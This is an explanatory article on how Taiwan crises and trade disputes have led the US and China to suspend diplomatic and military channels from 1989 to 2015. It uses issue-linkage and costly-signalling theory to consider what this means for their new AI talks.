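# How Taiwan crises and trade wars suspend US–China cooperation, and what this means for AI talks

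## What it means to suspend a channel, and why governments do it

The US and Chinese governments deal with each other through channels, which are standing arrangements such as yearly dialogues between ministers, working groups of officials and telephone lines between the two armed forces. Since 1989 the two governments have repeatedly suspended channels on one subject because of a dispute over another, most often Taiwan or trade. In August 2022, for example, China suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

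The practice continues. The Straits Times reported in *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026) that in September 2026 China told the United States it would cancel a meeting between the two countries' leaders later that month if Washington first approved new arms sales to Taiwan. The meeting's agenda included tariffs and the conflict with Iran. A shock is an event outside a channel's subject that puts the channel at risk, as an arms sale would have done here. In the same month the two governments agreed to open official talks on artificial intelligence and a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and a shock could halt those too.

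### Kinds of channel and degrees of interruption

Leaders' meetings are rare and take months to prepare. They give lower-level officials a deadline, so agreements tend to cluster around them. In cabinet dialogues, finance, commerce or foreign ministers meet fairly regularly to discuss a broad agenda. Working groups of civil servants and technical experts take one item from that agenda, such as export controls or drug trafficking, and meet more often and with less press attention.

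Military talks range from meetings between defence ministers to maritime talks under a 1998 agreement, in which officers review close encounters at sea and in the air. A hotline lets one side explain itself quickly when something has gone wrong, and has no agenda.

All of these are official talks, which diplomats also call Track I. Unofficial talks, or Track II, bring together scholars, retired officials and company staff, who do not speak for their governments but often brief them afterwards.

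"Cutting off talks" can mean several things. A government can postpone a meeting that it still expects to hold, or cancel one meeting but keep the channel open. A minister can also decline an invitation, as China's defence minister did with his American counterpart in November 2024. That refusal was the first breakdown in the defence talks in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

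A suspension goes further, with one government announcing a halt to the whole channel and leaving open whether it will resume. A channel can also lapse without any announcement when the two sides never schedule the next meeting. Lapses are harder to spot from outside, and they can be harder to end because there is no decision for a leader to reverse. On a hotline, the interruption may be no more than an unanswered call. The equipment works, but the officer at the other end has no instruction to pick up.

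### Why Taiwan is the recurring cause

The Communist Party won China's civil war in 1949 and founded the People's Republic on the mainland, while the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan. The United States kept recognising the government in Taiwan as the government of China until January 1, 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. Beijing claims Taiwan but has never ruled it. Taiwan has 23.3 million people and elects its own leaders.

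Washington and Beijing managed this disagreement through three joint communiqués, worded so that both could sign. *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) sets out the key phrases. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait hold that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. In the 1978 communiqué, it recognised the People's Republic as China's sole legal government and again acknowledged the Chinese position on Taiwan.

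In the American reading, to "acknowledge" a claim is to take note of it without endorsing it. The two governments therefore use similar names for different positions. Beijing's one-China *principle* holds that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, while Washington's one-China *policy* takes no position on who holds sovereignty over the island.

The negotiators of 1978 set arms sales aside because they could not agree on them. Congress addressed the issue in the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979, which states that the United States "will make available" to Taiwan the defence articles and services it needs to defend itself. The act does not specify whether American forces would join in that defence. By 1982 the sales had become a serious irritant, and the two governments negotiated a third communiqué about them. The United States declared that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales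 to Taiwan and that sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity. It also said it intended to reduce them gradually, leading "over a period of time, to a final resolution", but the communiqué set no date.

The 1982 communiqué does attach a condition to the American promise to reduce arms sales to Taiwan, though only faintly. The promise opens with "Having in mind the foregoing statements", which refers to China's stated policy of seeking peaceful reunification. President Ronald Reagan was much blunter in an internal memo of the same day, which the American Institute in Taiwan reproduces in *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*. (The institute is the nonprofit through which Washington conducts its unofficial relations with the island.) Reagan wrote that American willingness to reduce sales depended "absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and called this linkage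 "a permanent imperative of U.S. foreign policy".

A month earlier, Reagan had also authorised a private message to Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo. In the message, now known as the Six Assurances, the United States said it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing before making them, to mediate between Taipei and Beijing, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act, or to take a position on Taiwan's sovereignty. It also said it would never press Taiwan to negotiate.

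It is unclear how far the Six Assurances bind a later president. The Congressional Research Service points out in *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) that five of the six are in the past tense in the original cable. Read strictly, those five are a record of what American negotiators had refused in 1982 and are not promises about the future. Congress has passed 11 laws since 2017 that refer to the assurances, but these laws have not settled the question.

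The question became relevant in May 2026, when President Donald Trump was holding back a $14 billion Taiwan arms package, a group of weapons sales that the administration reports to Congress together. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) quotes Trump calling the package "a very good negotiating chip" with China and telling reporters that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had discussed arms sales "in great detail". The following month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that "we don't consult with the Chinese on these sales". The package was still on hold at the end of September, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

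Beijing ranks the documents differently, treating the communiqués as binding and giving the American texts no standing. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called keeping to the communiqués an "international obligation" and a "prerequisite" for steady relations, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2026* (2026). Another spokesman, Zhao Lijian, dismissed the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances as "illegal and invalid", in CGTN's *China slams U.S.'s 'Taiwan Relations Act' and 'Six Assurances'* (2021). The state newspaper China Daily estimated in 2022 that American arms sales to Taiwan since 1979 had passed $70 billion, and cited this as proof of a broken promise.

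When Washington approves an arms package, Beijing calls it a breach of the 1982 communiqué, while Washington cites a statute and says China has not met the condition attached to the US promise in that communiqué. Visits by senior officials cause similar disputes, because the communiqués provide only for unofficial US relations with Taiwan and the two sides disagree about what counts as official. Neither dispute has an end date, and a new arms package or visit can reopen it in any year.

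### Issue linkage

In *The Politics of Linkage*, Stein (1980) defines issue linkage as a state making its course of action on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different area. This is often close to blackmail. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that in most of the well-known cases, a country strong in one area seemed to be trying to extend its bargaining power into others. But they added another motive, drawn from the economics of exchange, since linkage can produce agreements that neither side would sign separately.

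Suppose, for example, that China would gain 3 points from a deal on tariffs and the United States would lose 1, while the United States would gain 3 from a deal on drug trafficking and China would lose 1. Each deal alone has a loser who will refuse it, but the two together leave both countries 2 points ahead. The package is fragile, though, because if the tariff deal collapses, China is left with a 1-point loss and nothing in return, which gives it every reason to abandon the other deal too.

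Linkage can also be one-sided. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how President Richard Nixon, between 1969 and 1972, got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the matter to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. In Musgrave's model, a president proposes a package that either Congress or the foreign government can veto. Because he chooses the contents, he can pick the version closest to his own wishes that both will still accept, however little they like it. Yet Nixon refused to link security and textiles in dealing with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, where he had similar leverage. Musgrave concludes that a leader's freedom to resist linkage may matter more than the ability to force it.

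The literature also separates two kinds of linkage between subjects, which Betts (2006) explains in *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance*. Linkage is tactical when negotiators combine subjects for bargaining advantage, and substantive when they combine them because they believe that one affects the other. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, studied how changes in knowledge lead governments to redraw the boundaries of an issue.

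Climate and Taiwan have no real causal connection, so a government that links them is acting tactically. AI talks and export controls on advanced chips are closer to a substantive link, since developers need the chips to train the systems under discussion. A substantive link is probably harder to undo, because a political bargain does not remove the connection. Betts also argues, against purely tactical accounts, that a link persuades only if the other side can already see some relationship between the subjects. Beijing meets that requirement by treating the whole US–China relationship as a single subject, with Taiwan as its foundation.

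### Why stopping talks is an attractive signal

Governments often link issues more to be believed than to strike a bargain. Any government can say it cares about something, even if it is bluffing. The standard solution is a costly signal, an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of sending one. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will embarrass them at home if they back down.

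Suspending a channel fits neither description exactly and is closer to what Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls instalment costs, which the sender will bear in the future whether or not the other side responds. While a suspension lasts, the government that ordered it goes without the information and influence the talks provided, but it can end these losses at any time by resuming the talks. Quek notes that when the sender can escape future costs, the signal may need support from tied hands. A public demand can provide that support, because a government that has said talks will stay suspended until the other side corrects its conduct looks weak if it resumes them without a concession.

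A foreign ministry can suspend a channel in an afternoon with one statement, and can restore it almost as fast. It can choose a minor working group or a major dialogue, depending on how angry it wants to appear. Suspension also risks no lives and costs hardly any money. By comparison, Quek estimates that the United States pays about $260 million a year to maintain a single nuclear base in a NATO country, partly to show that it would defend its allies. Suspension is especially tempting when the other side wants the talks more, because that side then bears most of the loss.

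However, a suspension that is easy to bear may do little to make a threat credible. In Quek's experiments, threats with low instalment costs were no more credible than costless signals, and only high costs raised credibility. The same held for sunk costs and tied hands. Controlled experiments differ greatly from diplomatic crises, but the result suggests that a government gains little by suspending talks it never valued. To be credible, it has to suspend talks it values or cut several channels at once. That pushes it towards suspending military and crisis channels, which alarms the other side because both may need them if ships or aircraft collide.

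### Two official attitudes

On September 1, 2021, John Kerry, President Joe Biden's climate envoy, spoke by video link with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, while in Tianjin for negotiations. Wang said the American side wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but if deserts surrounded it, then "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". China's account of the meeting, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), says Wang also called on the United States to stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and to take concrete steps to improve relations.

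This position is deliberate, and there is a case for it. Cooperation needs some political trust, and a government that feels under pressure on the issue it ranks above all others will not readily help the country applying the pressure. To Beijing, keeping issues separate can look like an American attempt to cooperate only where China is useful and compete on everything else. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump in May 2026 that handling Taiwan well would keep the whole relationship stable and that handling it badly would put all of it "in great jeopardy". Daniel Kritenbrink, a former US assistant secretary of state, paraphrased the message in an article carried by To Vima: "You can't have constructive strategic stability and mismanage Taiwan at the same time."

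American officials think some subjects should be kept separate from wider disputes. Carbon emissions do harm whoever is to blame for a quarrel over Taiwan, and they harm third countries too. The officials apply the same reasoning to military channels, which they consider most necessary when relations are at their worst. Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told members of Congress in July 2021 that climate and human rights were "things we distinguish, and we can separate out", as CNN (2021) reported. Under this approach, Washington would not soften its criticism on human rights to get a climate agreement, and it asked Beijing not to withhold one in protest.

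Neither government is wholly consistent. Reagan's memo made linkage a permanent principle, and Trump's "negotiating chip" was a plain case of it. In 2021, though, Shi argued in *Climate crisis*, a column in the South China Morning Post, that Beijing saw climate diplomacy as one part of a grand bargain, while the Biden administration refused to trade concessions elsewhere for progress on climate. These positions left Kerry with little to bargain with, because his remit covered only climate.

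## 1989–2001: the Taiwan Strait crisis and the first freezes

On June 4, 1989, the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators in Beijing. The United States froze cooperation in response to the killings, not because of a dispute over Taiwan or trade. Over the next 12 years, the two governments interrupted their dealings three more times, after a US visa for Taiwan's president, the bombing of a Chinese embassy and a collision between US and Chinese aircraft.

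### The American cut of 1989

In the 1980s Washington treated China as a partner against the Soviet Union and sold it weapons. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a history written for Congress, lists transport helicopters, torpedoes, artillery-locating radars and a programme to modernise the electronics of China's F-8 fighters. These sales gave President George H. W. Bush something to withhold after the Tiananmen Square massacre. He suspended arms sales and military visits on June 5, 1989, and halted all high-level contacts on June 20, according to *After the Tiananmen Square Massacre* (The Diplomat, 2025). Washington also sought to postpone World Bank and other development loans to China.

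Bush broke his own ban within two weeks. He could not reach Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, by telephone, so he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, to Beijing. Deng received Scowcroft on July 2. ChinaFile's *The Other Tiananmen Papers* discusses the declassified White House record of the meeting. Deng accused the United States of helping to cause the unrest and told Scowcroft that Washington would have to "untie the knot". The envoys returned publicly in December, and the White House then admitted to the July trip, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reveals Secret Mission to Beijing in July* reported. In talks with them, China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, outlined parallel steps, never formally linked, by which the two countries could resume cooperation.

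Scholars and former officials still disagree about Bush's secret diplomacy. David Shambaugh, the China scholar who collected the papers, says Bush wanted to preserve the relationship "at all costs". A former National Security Council official, writing in the same ChinaFile discussion, asks whether Bush was too eager, given how badly Beijing wanted its World Bank loans back. That criticism seems fair if the ban is judged as a way to pressure Beijing, because sending envoys so soon showed Deng that Washington found the lack of contact difficult. But the envoys gave the two governments a way to discuss ending the freeze, which the public measures did not.

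The arms ban lasted longest because Congress wrote it into law in February 1990. The president can waive it case by case, but Kan found that it still covered weapons and police equipment in 2014. China cancelled the fighter programme in April 1990, and in December 1992 Bush ended the remaining arms deals and returned Chinese equipment and unspent money.

Talks resumed more slowly than Bush's envoys might have hoped. President Bill Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, began restoring high-level contacts in September 1993, and in November a Pentagon official held the first military talks since the killings. *China-U.S. Relations* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a chronology also prepared for Congress, reports that the Joint Economic Committee, a forum for the two finance ministries, met in January 1994 for the first time in more than four years. Defence Secretary William Perry visited Beijing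 in October 1994.

Clinton had meanwhile tried to link trade to human rights. China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave its exports the ordinary American tariff rates, lapsed unless the president renewed it each year. In May 1993 Clinton made the next year's renewal depend on progress in human rights. China did not make the progress he had asked for, but in May 1994 he renewed the status and dropped the condition.

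### A visa for Cornell

Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted to give a speech at Cornell University, where he had studied. In 1994 an institute funded by his party, the Kuomintang, signed a three-year, $4.5 million contract with a Washington lobbying firm, which set about getting him a visa. In early May 1995 the House of Representatives voted 396–0 in favour of the visit and the Senate 97–1. The votes did not bind Clinton, and his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had assured Qian that Lee would not get the visa, but Clinton approved it on May 22. According to Ross's *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, the decision reversed more than 25 years of American diplomatic practice.

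China escalated over the next four weeks:

- **May 22:** The commander of China's air force, who was touring the United States, went home five days early.
- **May 26:** Beijing postponed the defence minister's visit to Washington.
- **May 28:** The foreign ministry postponed talks on nuclear cooperation and on controlling the spread of missile technology. It also put off visits by two American officials responsible for arms control and military affairs.
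- **June 16:** A week after Lee's speech, Beijing recalled its ambassador, Li Daoyu.

The Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute* counted the postponement of the missile and nuclear talks as China's fourth protest in a week. Western diplomats in Beijing still considered the early measures "relatively mild", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Class Reunion That Might Shake US Ties With China*. Beijing then stopped all visits at vice-minister level and above and broke off its semi-official talks with Taiwan. US–China human rights talks also stopped in 1995 and did not resume until January 1999.

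Beijing reacted so strongly to Lee's visit partly because of earlier grievances. *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders, 2022), which draws on interviews with 29 American and Taiwanese officials and experts, calls the visa the catalyst of the crisis. Beijing already resented Bush's sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992 and Clinton's decision in 1994 to upgrade unofficial ties with the island. It also feared that Taiwan's new democracy was drifting towards independence. China's president, Jiang Zemin, had offered Taiwan negotiations in January 1995 and received a cool response, which may have weakened him against hardliners at home.

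### Missiles, carriers and an election

From July 21 to 24, 1995, China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea about 80 miles north-east of Taiwan. A week later Christopher met Qian in Brunei and handed him a letter in which Clinton said American policy on Taiwan had not changed. Qian wanted a fourth joint communiqué. Christopher refused, but told him that any future visits by Taiwanese leaders would be "personal, unofficial, and rare".

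Peter Tarnoff, an under secretary of state, continued the negotiations in Beijing in late August, as China was finishing ten days of live-fire exercises off its coast. In the American accounts, Tarnoff repeated Christopher's assurances, while Qian wrote that Tarnoff offered firmer limits, which persuaded China's leaders to restore high-level contacts. China did not get the ban on visits it wanted, and Jiang settled for a meeting with Clinton in New York on October 24 instead of the state visit to Washington he had hoped for. Li then returned to Washington, and Beijing accepted a new American ambassador.

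China kept up its military pressure after contacts were restored, now aiming it at Taiwan's voters. In November, shortly before Taiwan's legislative elections, 17,000 Chinese troops held exercises that included a practice landing. The Kuomintang did poorly, Washington said little, and the Chinese army seems to have concluded that the Americans would stay out of the next round as well.

Taiwan was due to hold its first direct presidential election on March 23, 1996. On March 8 China fired three missiles into waters less than 50 miles from Taiwan's two main ports, Keelung and Kaohsiung, and it fired a fourth on March 13. It was still March 7 in Washington when the launches began, and Liu Huaqiu, a senior Chinese foreign-policy official, was about to have dinner with Christopher, Lake and Perry. Perry warned him that an attack on Taiwan would have "grave consequences". Liu replied that China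 did not intend to use force, but the Americans were unsure whether to believe him.

On March 9 Clinton accepted his advisers' recommendation to send two aircraft carrier groups. The *Independence* took up a position east of Taiwan with more than 100 journalists on board, while the *Nimitz* sailed slowly from the Persian Gulf. Neither entered the Taiwan Strait, because American officials thought that would be too provocative. On March 22 Perry also postponed another planned visit by China's defence minister. Lee won the election the next day with 54 percent of the vote, and many observers thought China's attacks on him had helped him.

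An article from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, disputes that the visa caused the missile exercises. It argues that China's army could not have prepared manoeuvres on that scale within months and was training for capabilities its leaders had ordered by 1993. This is a plausible explanation of the capabilities but a less plausible one of the timing. Gunness and Saunders cite a declassified intelligence report that China's leaders chose the July launches from several options after the visa decision. They also describe how Jiang ordered the March exercises to coincide with the election.

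### What went on during the crisis

China suspended high-level visits, but much technical work continued. Teams from the American military mapping agency went to China in September 1995 to set up satellite tracking stations for a joint survey. In October the head of the US National Defense University toured a satellite control centre in Xian that no American had been allowed to see before. An American warship called at Shanghai in early 1996. From March 9 to 17, as the carriers headed for Taiwan, the Pentagon's top health official was in China, where he signed a memorandum on military medicine. These examples, from Kan's record of military contacts, suggest that the suspension mainly applied to publicized meetings of senior officers.

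Trade continued too. Clinton renewed China's most-favoured-nation status on June 2, 1995, 11 days after he approved the visa, and again on May 31, 1996. Opponents in the House tried to block both renewals and lost by wide margins. In February 1996 Clinton also waived part of the 1990 sanctions law so that American companies could export satellites to China.

The main trade dispute of the period was over pirated music, films and software. Washington threatened heavy sanctions in May 1996 and withdrew the threat in June, once it was satisfied that China was enforcing an earlier agreement. The dispute was connected to Taiwan once, when China reopened factories that made pirated compact discs, a step Gunness and Saunders count among its protests against the visa. But neither government changed the tariff rates on which most of their trade depended. American policymakers had expected China's concern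 for its economic development to restrain it after the July missile tests.

### Repairing relations, 1996–98

The recovery began with talks between the two leaders' advisers. Beijing had complained that it had no obvious person to deal with in the Clinton administration. In mid-February 1996 the administration gave Lake a larger role in China policy and asked him to open a dialogue with Liu. Their first talks coincided with the March missile launches and grew heated, but Lake went to Beijing in July. Two weeks after he left, the governments announced a series of visits, including the defence minister's visit, which Perry had postponed.

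In August 1996 the Pentagon announced that it would sell Taiwan $420 million of equipment, including Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. China objected strongly but kept to the arrangement, and its defence minister, Chi Haotian, arrived on schedule in December. By then Clinton and Jiang had agreed to exchange state visits, which gave both governments a reason to avoid disrupting preparations for them.

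Jiang went to Washington in October 1997, and Clinton spent nine days in China in June and July 1998. In Shanghai, Clinton said that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, "two Chinas", or Taiwanese membership of international bodies that require statehood. Critics at home accused him of changing American policy. These "three noes" were more useful to Beijing than Christopher's private assurances because Clinton had stated them publicly and in China.

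The summits also produced two channels for emergencies. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who had commanded American forces in the Pacific during the crisis, told a Chinese naval officer in December 1997, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number". The Pentagon had given Chi a draft agreement on safety at sea a year earlier. Defence Secretary William Cohen signed the final version, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in Beijing in January 1998, and the first full meeting under it took place that July.

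The agreement set up regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air, but it contained no rules for encounters between ships or aircraft and no procedure for communicating in a crisis. Kan summarises it as an agreement "to talk about talking". A hotline between the two presidents opened in May 1998. The Pentagon formally proposed a defence telephone link between the armed forces in 2004, and China signed an agreement on it in February 2008.

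### The Belgrade bombing

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American-led forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Their planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply facility. Clinton apologised, but Chinese leaders accused the United States of doing it deliberately. Protesters trapped the American ambassador in the US embassy in Beijing and burned a building at the US consulate in Chengdu.

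China suspended military contacts and stopped American warships from calling at Hong Kong. It also broke off arms-control talks and the human rights talks that the two governments had resumed only four months before. The two governments restored these contacts one at a time. China let warships into Hong Kong again in September 1999, and American officials went to Beijing in November to discuss restarting military contacts. In January 2000, a little over eight months after the bombing, a Chinese general, Xiong Guangkai, came to Washington for the yearly defence talks. Arms-control talks also resumed in 2000, but human rights talks did not resume until 2001.

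The break was again incomplete. A Chinese delegation that included military officers toured the United States from May 9 to 20 to discuss air traffic control. It visited Edwards Air Force Base in California on May 18, while contacts were officially suspended. Compensation helped settle the dispute over the embassy. In July Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million for the Chinese casualties, and Congress later provided $28 million for the damage to the building.

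The largest negotiation of 1999 was over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which sets the rules for most international commerce. China and the United States had to agree on terms before China could join, and they did so in November, before regular military talks had resumed. They reached agreement despite a second quarrel over Taiwan that summer, when Lee described the island's relations with the mainland as "special state-to-state ties" and Chinese fighters flew across the middle of the strait. China had wanted membership for years, and delaying it would have hurt China much more than suspending the military talks did.

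Congress also limited those talks. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000 barred the Pentagon from giving Chinese officers "inappropriate exposure" to certain American operations. The restriction followed allegations of Chinese espionage and was not a response to the Belgrade embassy bombing, but China's army later cited it as a reason for suspending contacts.

### The EP-3 collision

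On April 1, 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the military held its 24 crew members for 11 days. President Jiang Zemin demanded an apology and compensation. American officials blamed Chinese pilots, who had begun intercepting reconnaissance flights aggressively the previous December.

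The two governments had built their new channels for this kind of accident, but the channels did little to help. In the first hours of the crisis, neither the foreign ministry nor the army answered or returned calls from Prueher, by now the American ambassador in Beijing, so knowing whom to call made no difference. According to Kan, the crisis also exposed the limits of the presidential hotline and the maritime agreement. The agreement contained no crisis procedure. Officers held a special meeting under it in Guam on September 14 and 15, five and a half months after the collision, to discuss safe flying and the right of damaged aircraft to land.

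This time Washington cut back military exchanges. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already begun a sceptical review of them before the accident. A Pentagon memo of April 30 outlined a complete suspension, but the White House objected, and Rumsfeld instead required approval for each contact. He also ruled out visits to China by American ships and aircraft, telling reporters on May 8 that "it really wasn't business as usual". The Americans did not get their plane out of China until July 3.

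On April 24, during this dispute, President George W. Bush approved Taiwan's requests for diesel-electric submarines, P-3 anti-submarine aircraft and four destroyers, an unusually large arms offer. The next day he told an interviewer that the United States would be obliged to do "whatever it took" to help the island resist a Chinese attack. Because Rumsfeld was already restricting military exchanges, Beijing had fewer left to cancel in protest.

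The restrictions outlasted the quarrel over the plane. When China's vice-president, Hu Jintao, visited the Pentagon in spring 2002, Chinese media reported an agreement to resume military exchanges, but the Pentagon said the two sides had agreed only to discuss how to proceed. The yearly defence talks resumed in late 2002, after Jiang visited Bush at his Texas ranch, and Rumsfeld did not go to China until October 2005.

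## 2008–2015: military exchanges halted over arms sales to Taiwan

Taiwan's opposition controlled the legislature and held up most of the weapons that George W. Bush offered the island in April 2001. It refused to pass a special budget for them, even after the government cut the budget from $18 billion in 2004 to $9 billion in 2005 by dropping everything but the submarines. In 2007 the legislature approved money for some of the weapons. The sales then began to reach the US Congress, and China cancelled military exchanges in response.

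### How a sale becomes public

The legal basis for Taiwan's arms purchases is the Taiwan Relations Act, not the general law on arms exports (Congressional Research Service, 2020), but the Pentagon handles them much like other government-to-government sales. Taiwan's military decides what it needs and sends a letter of request. This stage has no time limit, according to the Defense Security Cooperation University's training text *Foreign Military Sales Process*. American officials then draft a letter of offer with a price and terms, which usually takes 45 to 150 days.

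Meanwhile the State Department confidentially tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees about the sale. Since 2012 the committees have had 20 to 40 days to raise objections. For a buyer like Taiwan, the president must then formally notify Congress 30 days before issuing the offer if the sale includes major equipment worth $14 million or more, or other defence articles and services worth $50 million or more. Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop a sale, but it has never blocked one that way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Taiwan then signs the offer and pays a deposit, and the weapons may arrive years later.

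Beijing reacts mainly to the notification to Congress, which is usually the first official step to make a date, a list of weapons and a price public. The president chooses when to send it. The Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University, advises readers to treat a sale as "hypothetical" until then. Beijing reacts much less to deliveries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the value of American weapons delivered to Taiwan fell from $4.3 billion in 2004–2007 to $2.9 billion in 2008–2011, while new agreements rose from $1.0 billion to $6.5 billion. China's protests became more serious in the second period, when Washington was announcing more sales but delivering less.

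### The 2008 package

China had responded similarly to arms sales a year earlier. After the Bush administration notified Congress of sales in September and November 2007, China refused to hold several exchanges, including that year's military maritime talks. It also turned US ships away from Hong Kong, among them two minesweepers in distress and the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, whose crew had planned to spend Thanksgiving there with their families. The maritime talks took place the following February.

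For most of 2008 Bush sent Congress no major notifications of arms sales to Taiwan, and some members suspected him of freezing them. On October 3 he notified Congress of six programmes at once. Each was legally a separate sale, but announcing them on one day gave Beijing a single large figure to protest against. President Barack Obama also announced several sales at once in 2010 and 2011.

| Date notified | Total value | Main items | Left out |
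|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2008 | $6.5 billion | Patriot PAC-3 missiles, Apache helicopters, Harpoon and Javelin missiles | Submarine design, Black Hawk helicopters, new F-16C/D fighters |
| January 29, 2010 | $6.4 billion | More PAC-3 missiles, 60 Black Hawk helicopters, two minehunting ships | Submarine design, new F-16C/D fighters |
| September 21, 2011 | $5.9 billion | Upgrades for Taiwan's older F-16A/B fighters, pilot training, spare parts | Submarine design, new F-16C/D fighters |
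| December 16, 2015 | $1.8 billion | Two used frigates, anti-tank missiles, amphibious vehicles | Help with Taiwan's own submarine programme |

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2009 that Bush had also split the Patriot missile sale in two. This left the second half for his successor.

China suspended some military exchanges and talks on weapons proliferation in October 2008. The Pentagon's spokesman complained of "continued politicization". David Sedney, a Pentagon official, failed to restart the exchanges on a visit to Beijing in December. He returned at the end of February 2009 for the annual defence policy talks, which he called "the best set of talks" he had experienced. At those talks, the Chinese side repeated its objections to arms sales and to American legal limits on military contacts.

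The two navies kept working together during the suspension, coordinating patrols against pirates off Somalia in January 2009. Restoring talks did not make the sea near China safer. Within a week of Sedney's second visit, Chinese ships and aircraft began harassing two unarmed American surveillance ships, the *Victorious* and the *Impeccable*, and risked a collision. Defence Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he had not used the new defence hotline.

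### The selective cut of 2010

By autumn 2009 relations looked better. General Xu Caihou, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces, toured American bases in October and agreed with Gates on a programme of visits and exercises. Gates was due to visit China in 2010. Obama did not notify Congress of any major arms sales to Taiwan in 2009, but he notified it of five on January 29, 2010.

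The next day, China said it would postpone some military exchanges and deputy-minister talks on arms control, impose sanctions on the American companies involved, and let the dispute affect its cooperation on international problems. The public threat to companies was new. Kan reports that China's embassy in Washington called an executive of one defence firm on a personal line at a weekend with an implied warning. The company told the embassy to take its complaints to the State Department. The sanctions threat stayed vague, perhaps because the obvious targets, Boeing and General Electric, also had civilian business in China that mattered to both sides.

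Many of the exchanges China then "suspended" had not yet been arranged. Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, said on February 22 that he knew of no military activity already under way that had been called off. China declined several smaller exchanges, such as visits by students of the National War College. But it let the carrier *Nimitz* call at Hong Kong in February, and in April it received a Pentagon official who was looking for the remains of Americans missing from past wars. Beijing had also postponed a February trip by the deputy secretary of state, James Steinberg, but he was in China by early March.

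The top-level meetings that spring went ahead as well. Hu Jintao, China's president, attended Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April. In late May Beijing hosted the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting led by the American secretaries of state and the treasury and their Chinese counterparts. The Pentagon sent an assistant secretary and its Pacific commander, Admiral Robert Willard. A Chinese rear admiral, Guan Youfei, lectured them on American faults, and China's army turned down briefings on US nuclear policy. Despite its January warning about cooperation on international problems, China voted in June for new United Nations sanctions on Iran, which Washington badly wanted.

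The most visible part of the cut was the Chinese army's refusal to receive Gates. He had hoped to visit China in early June on his trip to Singapore for the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence ministers. Most people attributed the refusal to American arms sales, but Kan suggests another reason. On May 20 South Korea had announced that North Korea sank its warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and China was still supporting the North. A visit by Gates would have been awkward for Beijing that month even without the arms sales. China's defence minister, Liang Guanglie, later said the refusal was a matter of timing.

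Beijing started repairing the military relationship because Hu was due in Washington for a state visit in January 2011. In September 2010 the Chinese army told a visiting Pentagon official that it wanted to resume all exchanges. Liang invited Gates to Beijing at a meeting of Asian defence ministers in Hanoi on October 11 and 12. The maritime talks took place in Honolulu that same week, eight and a half months after the arms sale notification. Gates reached Beijing on January 9, ten days before Hu's White House visit.

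The visit showed how little the restored talks could settle. Gates proposed a dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cybersecurity, and Liang agreed only to "study" it. During the visit, China's air force test-flew a new stealth fighter, the J-20. When Gates asked Hu about the flight, Hu seemed surprised by it.

### Milder responses in 2011 and 2015

When Obama notified Congress of the F-16 upgrades in September 2011, China postponed a visit by Willard, a tour by the US Army Band, an anti-piracy drill in the Gulf of Aden and a medical exercise with a Chinese hospital ship. Senior talks continued, with China hosting the yearly Defence Consultative Talks in Beijing that December and the two defence ministers exchanging visits in 2012.

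Obama had helped by not selling Taiwan the new F-16C/Ds it had been requesting since 2006. Both governments also had more military contact to protect by then. In June 2011, Liang had become the first Chinese defence minister to attend the Shangri-La Dialogue, where he met Gates, as the U.S. Air Force's *US Chinese leaders note progress on military ties* reported.

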